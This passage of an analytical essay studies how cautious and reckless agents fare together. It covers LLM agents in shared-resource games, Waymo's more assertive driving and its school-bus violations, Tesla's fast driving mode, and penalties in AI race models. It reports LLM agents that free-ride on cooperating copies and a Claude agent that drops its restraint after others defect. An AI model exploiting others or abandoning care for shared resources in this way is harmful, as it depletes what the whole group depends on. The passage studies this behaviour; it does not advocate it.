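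In the first game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating, and everyone shares the benefit. In the second game, set in an orchard, a picked apple grows back only if other apples are still hanging nearby, so agents that pick everything destroy the supply.

Guo and colleagues first ran teams of identical agents. In one round of the river game with five GPT-6-Luna agents, one ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while another cleared 49 patches of waste and ate none. Over repeated rounds, fewer agents did the cleaning in nearly every team. Copies of one model can therefore exploit one another, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal which copy would do the cleaning.

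The researchers then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and three open-source models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In the river game, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after noting that one of the others never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. One cautious agent in five was enough to help everybody, but that agent bore most of the burden. It did far worse than it had among its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

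In the orchard, teams of only Claude agents scored 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for other recent models, partly because they waited for apples to regrow. The only Claude agent in the mixed team soon stopped waiting. "Apples held back mostly go to others", it noted after one round. The orchard died as quickly as it had with the other models alone, and the Claude agent's advantage disappeared.

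To measure the payoffs in the two games, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves, and varied the number of cooperators from none to all five. In the river game, a lone cooperator earned more than it would have if nobody had cleaned, but an agent surrounded by cooperators did better by being selfish. This is the pattern of Chicken, in which some caution persists alongside recklessness. In the orchard game, an agent did better by being selfish however many of the others cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

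Even all-Claude teams couldn't keep the orchard alive. It lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on it died sooner, because nearly all of the agents concluded that the others would strip the trees anyway. Agents could punish one another with a beam that sent its target away and froze it for 12 of the round's 400 steps. The Claude agent in the mixed team noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice hadn't stopped it. The penalty was probably too small to make conditional caution work.

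### How many restrained agents a resource needs

Two games on three maps each are a small sample, and results with one restrained agent in five are weak evidence of what two or four would achieve. For some games, this can be calculated directly from the rules.

In one such game, from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents draw on a shared stock such as a forest. In each round, a greedy agent takes its full share and a restrained agent takes half its share. The remaining stock then regrows, faster when the forest is far from full. If every agent is greedy for a single round, nothing remains and the forest never recovers.

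Let x be the share of restrained agents and s the stock as a fraction of the most the forest can hold. After the harvest, sx/2 remains, and it grows by 2 × (sx/2) × (1 − sx/2). The stock stays the same from round to round when

s = 3/x − 2/x²

This gives the following long-run results if nobody changes behaviour.

| Restrained share | Stock in the long run | Total harvest per round, as a share of a full forest |
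|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 100% | 50% |
| **90%** | 86% | 48% |
| **80%** | 63% | 38% |
| **70%** | 20% | 13% |
| **Two thirds or less** | 0% | 0% |

The forest survives only if more than two thirds of the agents are restrained, so two thirds is a sharp performance threshold. There is no adoption threshold, because a greedy agent takes twice as much as a restrained one in every round, however many agents are restrained. Agents that copied whoever had harvested most would gradually become greedy until the forest was gone. These results follow from the game's rules alone and don't show how language models play it.

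### Whose success an agent copies

Restraint can spread if agents compare themselves with a wider group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players at a table start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, all the players lose their savings with probability p. A player's fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round, and the group reaches the target exactly if all six contribute that amount.

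The experiment treated each language model as a strategy and let the strategies that earned more spread by imitation. When the whole population played as one group, the model that contributed least won out, and the group reached its target less often. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, the model that contributed its fair share won out when the risk was moderate or high.

For example, suppose five players at a table give their fair share and one gives nothing, so the pool reaches only 100. If p is 0.9, the free-rider keeps 4 units on average and each of the others keeps 2, so a player who sees only this table will copy the free-rider. But at a table where all six give their fair share, everyone keeps 20, so a player who can see other tables has a good reason to copy the players there instead.

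Fair players still need to meet one another. If the population contains only these two types and tables form at random, a fair player earns more on average than a free-rider when the fair share of the population is above

((1 − p)/p)^(1/5)

This adoption threshold is 64% when the risk p is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.6. There is no threshold when p is 0.5 or less. The real thresholds would differ because the language models in the experiment didn't all fit these two types, and a player who gives extra can make up for a free-rider at the same table.

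## What operators and regulators can change

An operator whose cautious agents keep losing time can make them less cautious, as Waymo did in 2025. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, said it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the service could not have grown in San Francisco's busy streets without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymos now do too.

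Ludwick gave disruption as the reason, not exploitation, though a car that waits for everyone has both problems. People around San Francisco described Waymos that changed lanes in a tunnel, set off at a four-way stop alongside the next car instead of waiting their turn, and accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed. Police in San Bruno stopped one that had made an illegal U-turn. Going round a parked truck when the other lane is clear is hardly reckless, but an illegal U-turn may be. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often the cars had done such things a year earlier.

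### The school buses

In the same months, Waymos began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The law requires drivers to stay stopped while such a bus flashes its red lights or holds out its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA thought there had probably been other such incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

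Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

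The violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

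The fact that most of the violations came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds. The fault had existed for only about two months before the update, and NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation almost a year after the update. If NHTSA kept counting violations for most of that year, most of them could have come after the update even if the rate had fallen sharply.

It is unclear whether assertiveness caused any of this. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, attributes several incidents to the cars' "new fearless streak", though not the school buses in particular. The timing fits, and both Ludwick's changes and the feature in the recall were meant to stop cars from obstructing others. But the feature was older than the violations, and in September the prediction changed, not the feature. Waymo says a car passed the bus to get out of its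 way. The company has an interest in a narrow explanation, but no outside investigator has published a different one.

At least one later case, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026), had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Until then, the car had behaved more cautiously than the five human drivers who passed the same bus.

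Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive, and its cars illegally passed school buses, but nobody has shown that the change in driving style caused the violations. Waymo's own figures also don't show a general decline in safety. Bindley's article cites the company's figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes by September 2026. However, these are running totals, which would be slow to show the effect of a new driving style.

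### Tesla's faster setting

Tesla lets drivers choose among several speed profiles for its Full Self-Driving system, which a human must supervise. The company has said that the Mad Max profile offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Cars in the same fleet can therefore differ in how cautiously they drive, and the share of cautious cars can change whenever drivers switch profiles.

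In October 2025, NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information about the profile after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. The agency also said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying the law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

NHTSA's formal actions had stated subjects other than Mad Max. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into traffic safety violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, which covered about 2.9 million cars (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Its letter to Tesla that December concerned traffic signals, signs and lane markings, among other things. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026) reports that a separate investigation, which the agency widened in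 March 2026, was about poor driving conditions. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's evidence, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. None of these actions is a recall or an order aimed at Mad Max.

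Holding drivers responsible gives them a reason to choose a slower driving profile, but gives the manufacturer much less reason to stop offering the fast one. With a driverless taxi, the regulator has to hold the company responsible.

### Holding one's place without crashing

Waymo's change made its cars more assertive in general. Under conditional caution, a car holds its place only against a driver who tries to push in, and it still avoids a crash. If this works, it removes the reward for exploitation without making the car reckless.

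Holding speed is a bluff if the car will always brake in the end, and a driver who knows this only has to keep coming. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car can hold its speed until about a second before a collision, and then must give way. This deters drivers who decide early, but a determined one still wins. The car therefore needs a consequence it would actually impose, such as the horn or the milder penalties that Camara and Fox proposed.

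The car must also recognise when another driver is deliberately pushing in. Suppose this happens in 10 of every 1,000 encounters. A detector that catches 9 of the 10, and is wrong about only 2% of the others, will also flag about 20 harmless encounters. So about two-thirds of the drivers the car stands firm against will be confused, distracted or already committed to the turn. Waymo's school-bus fault shows how a change in prediction can make a car drive on where it used to yield correctly. A shared update puts the same error in thousands of cars within days.

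Nobody has yet measured how human drivers respond to an automated car that does this well. The reports from San Francisco don't show it either, because Ludwick's example was a parked truck, which wasn't competing with the car. In Song's cut-in model, making drivers less certain that the car will yield should reduce the capacity lost when automated cars make up a middling share of traffic, and lower the performance threshold along with it.

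Conditional caution could also create an adoption threshold, as in the earlier worked example, but it helps most once cautious agents are fairly common. The first few cautious agents bear the losses from nearly every confrontation and barely change the average reckless driver's results.

### Hiding which cars are automated

Hiding which cars are automated is easier, at least in principle. If drivers can't tell which cars are automated, they can't single them out. In the Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps when the same car looked automated, which is good evidence that they respond to a car's appearance.

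Leaving automated cars unlabelled protects them less as automation spreads. Suppose a driver gains 5 by cutting in on a car that yields and loses 10 if it doesn't. Cutting in then pays off on average if more than two thirds of cars yield. If every automated car yields and 30% of human drivers do, this threshold is reached when about 52% of cars are automated. Above that level, drivers who can't tell the cars apart cut in on everyone, including human drivers who won't yield. Just above it, about a third of attempts end in a conflict that a visible label would have prevented.

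Leaving cautious agents unmarked protects them from exploitation for longer when a mistake could be fatal. In the crosswalk example, the acceptable risk was one in ten million. If one human driver in 100,000 fails to stop and automated cars always stop, pedestrians who can't tell which cars are automated should keep waiting until 99% of cars are.

The main drawback of disguising automated cars is that other people lose a useful warning. Some drivers leave more room behind a car they know to be automated, which matters because when other vehicles hit these cars, they mostly do so from behind. Police also need to know whether a car is automated. When officers in San Bruno approached a Waymo, the window rolled down and a remote operator spoke to them through a speaker. In any case, robotaxis are hard to disguise while they carry sensors on the roof.

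Concealment therefore matters most early on, when it reduces cautious agents' losses and so may lower an adoption threshold. Software agents can hide much more easily, but this includes reckless agents, whose concealment would undermine any conditional caution that relies on an agent's identity or record.

### Keeping the two apart

Separation reduces mixed encounters directly. Lyu and colleagues' clustering number, O (0 for random mixing, 1 when the two types never meet), can also show what separation does to incentives. Take the original Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1), where caution dies out from any starting share. With clustering, a cautious agent meets another cautious agent with probability x + O(1 − x), and a reckless agent meets a cautious one with probability x(1 − O). The average advantage of being cautious works out as

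3O − 1

The result no longer depends on the share of cautious agents. If O is above one third, caution has a higher payoff than recklessness at every share, so there is no adoption threshold. Caution still dies out if O is below one third.

Reserving a lane for automated cars leaves less road for other cars. If one lane out of three is reserved when automated cars make up 10% of traffic, the other 90% must share two lanes, and each of those lanes carries 35% more cars than before. The reserved lane carries its share of traffic only when about a third of cars are automated. Separate lanes may also give the manufacturer less reason to make its cars careful, as they did in Di and colleagues' liability model.

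Operators can separate automated cars from other road users by time of day, without new lanes. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and dropoff hours, Education Week reports. The districts wanted to keep the cars away from children rather than protect the cars from anyone. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped service during those hours or planned to. The Austin district was still making the request in January 2026.

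Cautious agents can't set an example to reckless ones they never meet, so if the two groups are separated, it would take more cautious agents to change the whole population. But separation also makes the cautious group safer from a reckless minority, which is useful for language-model agents that copy their neighbours.

### Limits outside the agent

The remedies above depend on how agents respond to one another, but a limit in the environment can work without changing any agent's disposition. The storage system in the build-cache incident could have blocked the deletion of a file that another team was using, no matter which agent requested it or why.

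Waymo's trouble on freeways shows why this is attractive. After its cars had problems with construction zones in spring 2026, the company kept them off freeways while it looked for the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June (NHTSA recall filing, 2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymos were involved in another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" and barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

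Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the company then left freeways in its other markets too. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes. For now, the remedy is to stay off freeways. (A second recall on the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.)

The June update was meant to improve how the cars behave in construction zones, but it evidently didn't do enough. Banning the cars from freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes even if nobody understands the fault. It also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well, and perhaps adds some risk on the streets that the cars use instead.

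Such a limit works only as well as it is enforced. In October 2025, a routing error put an unqualified Waymo on US 101. Asking a person to approve each risky action can also fail, as the remote assistant's wrong answer showed. Someone also has to define the danger in advance. A computer can check whether another team is using a file, but a rule that blocks overly aggressive bids is much harder to write.

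Limits of this kind matter most at the start, because they make a system safer even if no agent is cautious and the system hasn't reached a performance threshold. They may also stop recklessness from spreading by example, which happened in Vaid's experiments and the collusion game, because agents have little reason to copy an action that never succeeds.

### Penalties and rewards

Regulators can instead leave the reckless action available and make it less profitable, but the effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Bot Mutiny mentions tickets of $300 in Austin. At that rate, the 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing would have totaled $3,600 over seven weeks in which the fleet drove about 14 million miles. Losing access to freeways must have cost the company far more.

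*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines penalties and rewards in the AI race model. In this version, safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it, but doing so slows them down too. They can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, which again slows them down somewhat.

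If an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 33% to 78%. In this zone, imitation works against safety even though safety would benefit everyone. An ideal penalty would make safety win throughout the zone and leave behaviour at lower risks unchanged. The table shows the effects of two penalties that Han and colleagues later studied, calculated from the payoffs of a short race.

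| Penalty | Unsafe developer's speed | Safe developer's speed | Safety is risk-dominant when the disaster risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.5 | 1 | Above 78% |
| **Costly to the punisher** | 0.5 | 0 | Above 60% |
| **Cheap for the punisher** | 0.5 | 0.7 | At any level |

The penalty that stops the punisher altogether closes less than half of the dilemma zone, because the unsafe rival still wins. The penalty that slows the punisher less closes the whole zone, but it also lets the punisher win the race, so safe development takes over even when there is hardly any risk. At a disaster risk of 10%, two unsafe developers would average 1.35 each, while two safe ones would get 1. Han and colleagues call it over-regulation when a penalty slows work that would have been worth the risk.

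A regulator could avoid this by penalising only development in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know both the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and it usually knows neither for a new technology.

The charge of over-regulation also depends on ignoring the public's losses, as the race model does. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses of about 2.3 times what an unsafe developer stood to win, universal safety would be the better outcome once the risk reached 10%, rather than 33%. Much of the supposedly excessive caution would then be justified.

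Rewarding safe developers doesn't slow unsafe ones, so it doesn't hold back low-risk work. Han and colleagues conclude that in several scenarios rewards make development both safe and faster. For example, if a reward raises a safe rival's speed by 1 and lowers the giver's by 0.3, two safe developers that reward each other both speed up from 1 to 1.7. Safety then becomes risk-dominant when the risk of disaster is above 62%.

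However, other safe developers can exploit these rewards. A safe developer that accepts help but gives none moves at a speed of 2, while the rival that helps it moves at 0.7 and loses the race. Penalties are less vulnerable to free-riding because, once everyone is safe, a developer that never punishes does no better than one that would. A government could avoid free-riding on rewards by paying for them itself.

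Both tools work mainly by changing the adoption threshold, and they matter most when the share of cautious agents is below it. In a Stag Hunt, but not in Chicken, a regulator might be able to withdraw a penalty once enough agents are cautious.

It is less clear that people would respond as the model assumes. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, people barely responded to the disaster risk, whereas Claude Opus 5 responded strongly in the same game. A fine might therefore influence some AI agents more predictably than it influences people. But neither experiment tested fines, and losing everything by bad luck differs from paying a known penalty.

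### Promises with a penalty attached

In their 2021 paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues propose a way to work around the regulator's lack of information. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. Only a developer that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a sanction, so one that refuses to sign can take risks freely.

A willing developer also develops unsafely if its rival refuses to sign, so it never ends up as the lone safe developer that loses the race. At a disaster risk of 50%, with the same speeds as before, two developers that sign get 1 each, and any other honest pair gets 0.75 each. If the act of signing doesn't lower a developer's payoff, signing can't leave it worse off, so there is no adoption threshold. If signing lowers the payoff by 0.05 even when the rival refuses, there is a small threshold, at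 20% of developers.

At a disaster risk of 10%, an honest pair gets 1.35 each without an agreement, so nobody has a reason to sign one. Developers sort themselves into the right group without telling a regulator how risky their work is, as long as they know the risk themselves.

Some rivals will sign an agreement and then break it. An outside institution can deter them if its sanction slows them by more than the speed they gain from cheating (0.5 here), because they would then be slower than their honest rivals and lose the race. If the rivals have to punish cheats themselves, some can sign but avoid the burden of punishing by leaving it to others. Han and colleagues found that agreements with sanctions from either source led to socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short race.

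These results are for two developers at a time. If five developers had to sign and each had an independent 90% chance of being willing, all five would sign only 59% of the time, and a single refusal would release the rest from the agreement. Such an agreement could matter a great deal early in a transition, when few developers would risk being safe alone, but it needs a way to handle developers who refuse to sign.

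Letting developers refuse to sign an agreement is also harmless only if they alone bear the risk. A developer may reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing its own investment. But if the same disaster would hurt people who never had a chance to sign, those people need a rule that applies to the developer whether or not it agrees.
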